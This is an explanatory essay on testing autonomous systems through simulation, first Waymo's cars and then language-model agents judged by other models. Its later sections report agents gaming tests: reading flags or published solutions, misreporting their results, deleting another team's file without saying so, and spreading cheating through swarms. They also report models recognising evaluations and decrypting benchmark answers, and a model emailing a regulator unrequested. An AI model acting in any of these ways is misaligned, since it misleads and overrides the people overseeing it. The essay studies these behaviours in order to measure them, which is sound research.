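By 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Developers repeat difficult situations on purpose in simulation and keep changing the software, so the simulated miles aren't a fair sample of real driving by one version of it. If they were, then with a perfect simulator and no deaths, 10 billion miles would have put the death rate below about a thirtieth of the human rate.

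Waymo bases its claim on its review procedures rather than on such a total. It says it decides whether a version is ready by checking it against approval guidelines, and it gives its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It also describes a formal safety review before its cars go onto public roads. The crash statistics come later and are used to check whether these procedures work.

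Part of the evidence comes from collision-avoidance tests, in which Waymo puts its software into conflicts with other road users and compares it with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This standard is demanding because many real drivers in the same position would be distracted or drunk. The comparison also makes unfair tests less of a problem, since a crash that the model driver also couldn't avoid is weak evidence against the software.

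A collision is about the easiest failure for a program to recognise. Two events in late 2025 involved failures of a different sort.

### The school buses and the power cut

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses stopped with their lights flashing. American drivers have to stop for such a bus because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin had counted about 20 cases, some after Waymo changed the software to prevent them.

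Stopped school buses are common, and any serious driving simulator could include one. But if a car drives past the bus when no child is crossing, there is no collision, so a check for collisions would pass every such run. Testers would need a separate rule that the car must stay stopped until the bus turns off its lights, and runs in which the car detects the lights late or from an awkward angle.

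The other event began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in the road, some at junctions, and the company suspended its service. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many sent one at once that the requests piled up.

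The engineers had clearly foreseen a dark traffic light. A simulation of one car at one dark junction would probably have passed, because the car would have asked for help and quickly received it. The failure came from the number of cars. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help every five minutes, which makes 200 requests a minute, and the staff can answer only 100. The backlog then grows by 100 requests every minute, even though each car does what its designers intended.

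A simulator that tests one car at a time cannot produce this problem, however many runs it makes. Testers would have had to simulate the whole fleet together with the people who support it. Even then, a collision check would have missed the problem, because a car waiting in the road does not hit anything. The zero-failure bound also requires independent runs, and they are not independent when one power cut affects every car in the city.

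### Whether a generated scene is a new situation

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a generative world model, a neural network that produces artificial scenes as a car's cameras and laser sensors would record them. It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a vast amount of video. Engineers can create a scene by describing it in words, and Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded street and an elephant on the road.

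An older simulator could show an elephant only if somebody had built one for it. The new model has learned what elephants look like from material unrelated to driving, so it can put one on a road where no Waymo car has ever encountered one. It can therefore simulate some situations that nobody explicitly modelled, which should reduce the share of real driving that the simulator can't produce.

This helps testers find faults much more than it helps them estimate a crash rate. To weight a failure, they have to know how often the situation occurs on the road and how often they simulated it. They can count the elephants they simulated, but nobody has good figures for elephants on American roads. Weighting is easier for common hazards such as construction sites, since road authorities know roughly how many there are.

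A generated scene can also look realistic without behaving realistically. A flooded street may reflect light convincingly while the simulated car grips the road as if it were dry. If the car drives through safely, that pass doesn't show that it would be safe on a real flooded street. Where engineers have a recording of a real drive, they can check the model by generating the same scene and comparing it with the recording. They can't do this for a tornado, and they need the model most for such unusual scenes.

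Engineers also have to think of an unusual scene, like the one with the elephant, before they can request it. They can let the model vary scenes by itself, but it then tends to recombine things it has seen. That could still be useful for roadworks, where familiar things such as cones, barriers, lorries and workers appear in many different arrangements. Testing on thousands of generated construction zones might well have exposed some of the trouble on freeways before passengers encountered it.

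Simulations from a world model would not have exposed the trouble in San Francisco. A world model generates what one car's sensors would record, and the most unusual thing the cars' sensors recorded that evening was dark traffic lights. They could not detect the queue of unanswered requests, which was in an office.

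## Language-model agents tested on simulated tasks and judged by other models

A software agent built on a language model deals almost entirely in text, so its surroundings are much easier to imitate than the streets, weather and other drivers in a driving simulator. Developers give the model tools, such as a command line or an email account. The model chooses an action, receives the result as text and chooses again until the task is finished. In a test, the results can come from a disposable computer, a script, or a second language model that plays the user.

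*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents before customers use them. The agent decides which tools to call, but receives made-up responses instead of responses from the bank's own systems. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests have caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the program for reading tool calls. Even if all 100 conversations passed, the zero-failure bound on the failure rate would be about 3%, and it would not cover anything the real systems do differently. Nubank therefore uses simulation to choose between candidates and live trials to decide what to deploy.

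### Checking the result or reading the transcript

The simplest oracle is a program that checks the final state. In many cybersecurity tests, the agent has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text called a flag, and the run passes if the flag is right. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 23 cybersecurity tasks to 22 models and then audited every run for cheating. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the flag from the test system's own files. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 41.5% of runs passed, but only 26.1% passed honestly, so more than a third of the passes involved cheating.

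The other kind of oracle is a language model that reads the transcript, the record of everything the agent did and received. In Petri, an open-source auditing tool, one model invents a scenario from a short instruction and plays the user and the tools, and a judge model then scores the agent's behaviour from 1 to 10. Such a judge can detect an agent reading the answer file and can assess tasks that have no single right answer. But its verdicts are uncertain, so developers compare them with human judgments.

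In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) labelled 65 Petri transcripts by hand to choose a judge. A judge that scored one quality at a time matched these labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all the qualities at once. The verdict on a transcript can therefore depend on how the judge is asked to score it.

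A judge's overall rate of agreement with people is a poor measure of how well it detects rare failures. If 1 run in 1,000 fails, a judge that passes every run agrees with people 99.9% of the time but catches no failures. Developers need to measure the share of failures the judge catches separately from the share of good runs it wrongly flags.

The human labels can be wrong too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The model's account of its work sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the model's code differed from those it had reported, in a way that mattered. This was a quick experiment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

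### Correcting a judge's count

Suppose an agent really fails in 1 run in 1,000. The judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good runs, which sounds respectable. In 100,000 runs, it would produce these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged runs are real failures, and the raw count overstates the failure rate elevenfold. A hand-checked sample can correct this. If people check 300 flagged runs at random and find 25 real failures, the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is about 8.3%. The corrected rate is

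true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall,

where recall is the share of real failures that the judge flags. Here that gives 1.089% × 0.083 / 0.9, or about 0.1%.

Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because the missed failures are among the nearly 99,000 runs the judge passed. If people check 1,000 of those runs and find no failures, up to about 0.3% of them all could still be failures. That would be roughly 300 missed failures, compared with the 90 the judge caught.

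The UK AI Security Institute deals with this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* by testing its cheating monitor on cases that people had already found by hand, and by presenting its results as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't catch missed cases. According to Kouremetis, NIST found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from one cybersecurity benchmark. Missed cases are only one possible reason this figure differs from Kouremetis's, since the two studies used different models and runs.

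*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) replaces the judge model with a program that detects when an agent takes a planted opportunity to cheat. The resulting counts are reliable, but they cover only the planted cheats.

Evaluators also have to repeat the correction when the agent changes. If a new version fails only once in 10,000 runs and the judge stays the same, fewer than 1% of the judge's flags will be real failures. Applying the precision measured on the old version would make the new one look almost as bad.

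### Cheating rates in chosen scenarios

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is its average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. The scores are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the highest score was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

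These differences are large enough to be useful for comparing models on the same tasks. The averages don't measure how often models cheat in real use, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios for what they might reveal. For example, an average of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats 20% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 24. If situations like that one made up half of a company's work, its agents would cheat in 10% of tasks, but if they made up 1 task in 10,000, the rate would be 1 in 50,000.

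Cheating seems to be concentrated in a few environments. On the benchmark that peralice used, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and nearly all of those cheating runs were in two environments.

The rate also depends on what other agents do. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents for *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026). In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When an agent had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, it cheated 94% of the time. Tests of one agent at a time would not reveal this effect, just as simulations of single cars would not have revealed Waymo's queue of requests in San Francisco.

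### Forecasting from the likeliest failures in a small sample

A popular model may answer billions of requests, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could still happen every day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond recording whether the model passes or fails on each test request. A language model's output is partly random, so the same request can produce different answers. A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. When that behaviour is a particular text, developers can calculate the chance without waiting for the text to appear, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of it.

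Most requests have a tiny elicitation probability, and the risk comes from the few with the largest. The more requests a model receives, the larger the largest one is likely to be. The method fits a curve from extreme-value statistics to the top of the sample, which amounts to

−ln(p_max) = c × n^(−d),

where p_max is the largest elicitation probability expected among n requests, and c and d are constants fitted to the data. On logarithmic scales this is a straight line, which developers can extend to larger n.

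In an invented example, a developer tests 1,000 requests and looks at the largest probability among all of them and in typical groups of 100:

| Requests | −ln(p_max) | Largest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 1 in 9 million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 12 | 1 in 160,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 9 | 1 in 8,100 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 1 in 160 | Forecast |

None of the 1,000 requests would have been likely to produce the behaviour in the test. But the worst of a million requests is forecast to produce it about once in 160 attempts.

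Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for behaviours including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. They acknowledge that they gave no uncertainty estimates and could have tested how well each curve fitted.

With 1,000 passes and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is only 0.3%, but it does not depend on the shape of a curve, as the forecast does. Both methods need the test requests to resemble later ones. If a new kind of user sends requests unlike any in the sample, the forecast will not reflect any added risk. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to track the largest elicitation probability after release, which would let developers update the forecast as use changes.

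### Subset simulation with a learned measure of danger

Subset simulation, which reaches a rare crash through successive stages of near misses, needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For a car this can be a distance in metres. There is no obvious equivalent for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its safety rules. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, obtain one from examples:

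1. A judge model processes safe and unsafe responses, and the program records the numbers inside its neural network for each.
2. A "ruler" turns these numbers into a single score, which is higher for responses closer to the unsafe ones.
3. The program runs subset simulation with this score in place of a distance.
4. Because a high score does not always mean a jailbreak, it then corrects the result with the same precision and recall formula as above.

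Wang and colleagues first tried SCARCE on a program that reads handwritten digits, where they could check its estimates by sampling directly. The program misread about 0.403% of slightly altered images. SCARCE's estimates were between 0.402% and 0.403%, while ordinary subset simulation gave 0.96%. On individual images, SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of subset simulation.

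In the jailbreak test, one language model attacked another, rewriting its prompts over up to 20 turns. SCARCE's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were uncertain by about ±28%, so this shows agreement within that margin of error, as Wang and colleagues point out.

The jailbreaks also counted as rare only because Wang and colleagues assumed that a small share of users attack. The attacks themselves succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. If 1 in 1,000 users attacks, the overall jailbreak rate is 1,000 times lower, but each attack is just as likely to succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method can find a failure that hardly any prompt produces.

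When the researchers switched to a different style of attack, the old correction gave an error of about 42%, which new labelled examples reduced to 2.9%. Wang and colleagues say that accuracy depends on how well the network's internal numbers separate safe responses from unsafe ones, and that the method does not cover open-ended use. The same judge model supplies both the ruler's numbers and the verdicts, so a jailbreak it does not recognise could go uncounted at every stage.

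SCARCE's statistical guarantee limits only overestimates. If each stage's estimate is not biased upwards, then with 95% confidence the final estimate is at most 20 times the true rate. To show that a system is safe, a developer needs the opposite guarantee, that the true rate is not far above the estimate.

### Models that recognise a test

Schiaparelli's software would have processed a sensor reading the same way whether it came from Mars or a simulator. A language model, however, is trained on a great deal of text about how people test language models, and it can respond to signs that it is being tested.

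In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

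OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when sorting its own transcripts, labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. The model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

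A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted. In the same study, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being tested in only 1.2% to 26.8% of runs in the alignment tests, which look for deception, cheating and similar behaviour. But a model can register a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined.

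Anthropic looks for such unspoken recognition in its own models. The company found it in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests of Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of its published safety report on that model. For the later Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted the transcripts in which recognition seemed to influence a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share was 43%, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models, and objects that the company gave little or no indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

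### What recognition does to a clean record

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of the test runs. Only the other runs show how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real. After n passes, the 95% bound on its failure rate in those situations is

3 / (n(1 − r)),

the same formula as for an oracle that misses a share r of all failures.

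The measurements for GPT-5.2 give a wide range of bounds. With 30,000 passes and r at 26.8%, the highest rate at which its reasoning mentioned a test, the bound is about 1 in 7,300. With r at 98.9%, the lowest rate at which it could spot a test when asked, the bound is only 1 in 110. If the model recognises every test, the runs give no bound, because real use is then a situation the simulator doesn't model, however accurately it copies everything else.

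It is less clear whether models behave better when they recognise a test. In peralice's experiment, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) lists studies that found an effect and another that found a small effect at most.

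Models can also behave worse in safety tests than in similar real situations, as all six models did in Hsu and Arnesen's (2026) *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. The models that did much worse in the tests were often those that guessed the purpose wrongly.

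A model that recognizes a test can also use that knowledge to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Recognition may therefore make a test score too good or too bad, and developers can't correct for it without measuring its effect on the particular model and test.

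### Making tests look real

One response is to make the signs of a test harder to spot. Ahlqvist and colleagues had the model running a Petri audit write several drafts of each move. A copy of the model under test criticised the drafts and picked the one that looked most like real use. To measure the result, they showed the tested model an audit transcript and a real one and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would pick the audit transcript half the time.

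| Model | Ordinary audits | Refined audits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helps, but all four models could still usually identify the audit. In coding tests, running the agent inside the same software programmers use raised the figure for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%, but for Opus 4.8 only from 2% to 3%.

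Making the audits more realistic also changed what they tested. The refined scenarios matched their instructions less closely, particularly in audits of GPT-5.5. In ordinary audits, that model had sometimes taken drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator. It did so when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly ordered to ignore the wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, so the behaviour disappeared from the results. The combination may be rare in real use, but it could still occur.

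### Replaying real conversations

The other response is to build tests from real use. Williams and colleagues took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Because they drew the conversations at random, their results can estimate how often a behavior occurs in real use, which Gray Swan's scenarios cannot. The model also identified these conversations as tests much less often than it did traditional tests, and on all three of the study's measures the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations.

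They then compared their predictions with what happened after release. Where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. For types of banned content, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, predictions of the actual rates were no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, though they were usually better where the rate had changed substantially.

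The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay system and the live one, and say they have since fixed what they think was the main difference. If they are right, the error arose mainly because the simulation didn't match real conditions closely enough, as with EO-1's testbed, rather than because the model recognized that it was being tested.

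Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions change files and other systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools' responses for coding agents. When the imitator had aids such as the original transcript, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, a second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

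Even a perfect replay covers only the kinds of request that users have already made, and only as many as developers can run. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including it. They suggest importance sampling to find such failures, but add that it would not help if a new model could do things that old conversations never prompted it to do.
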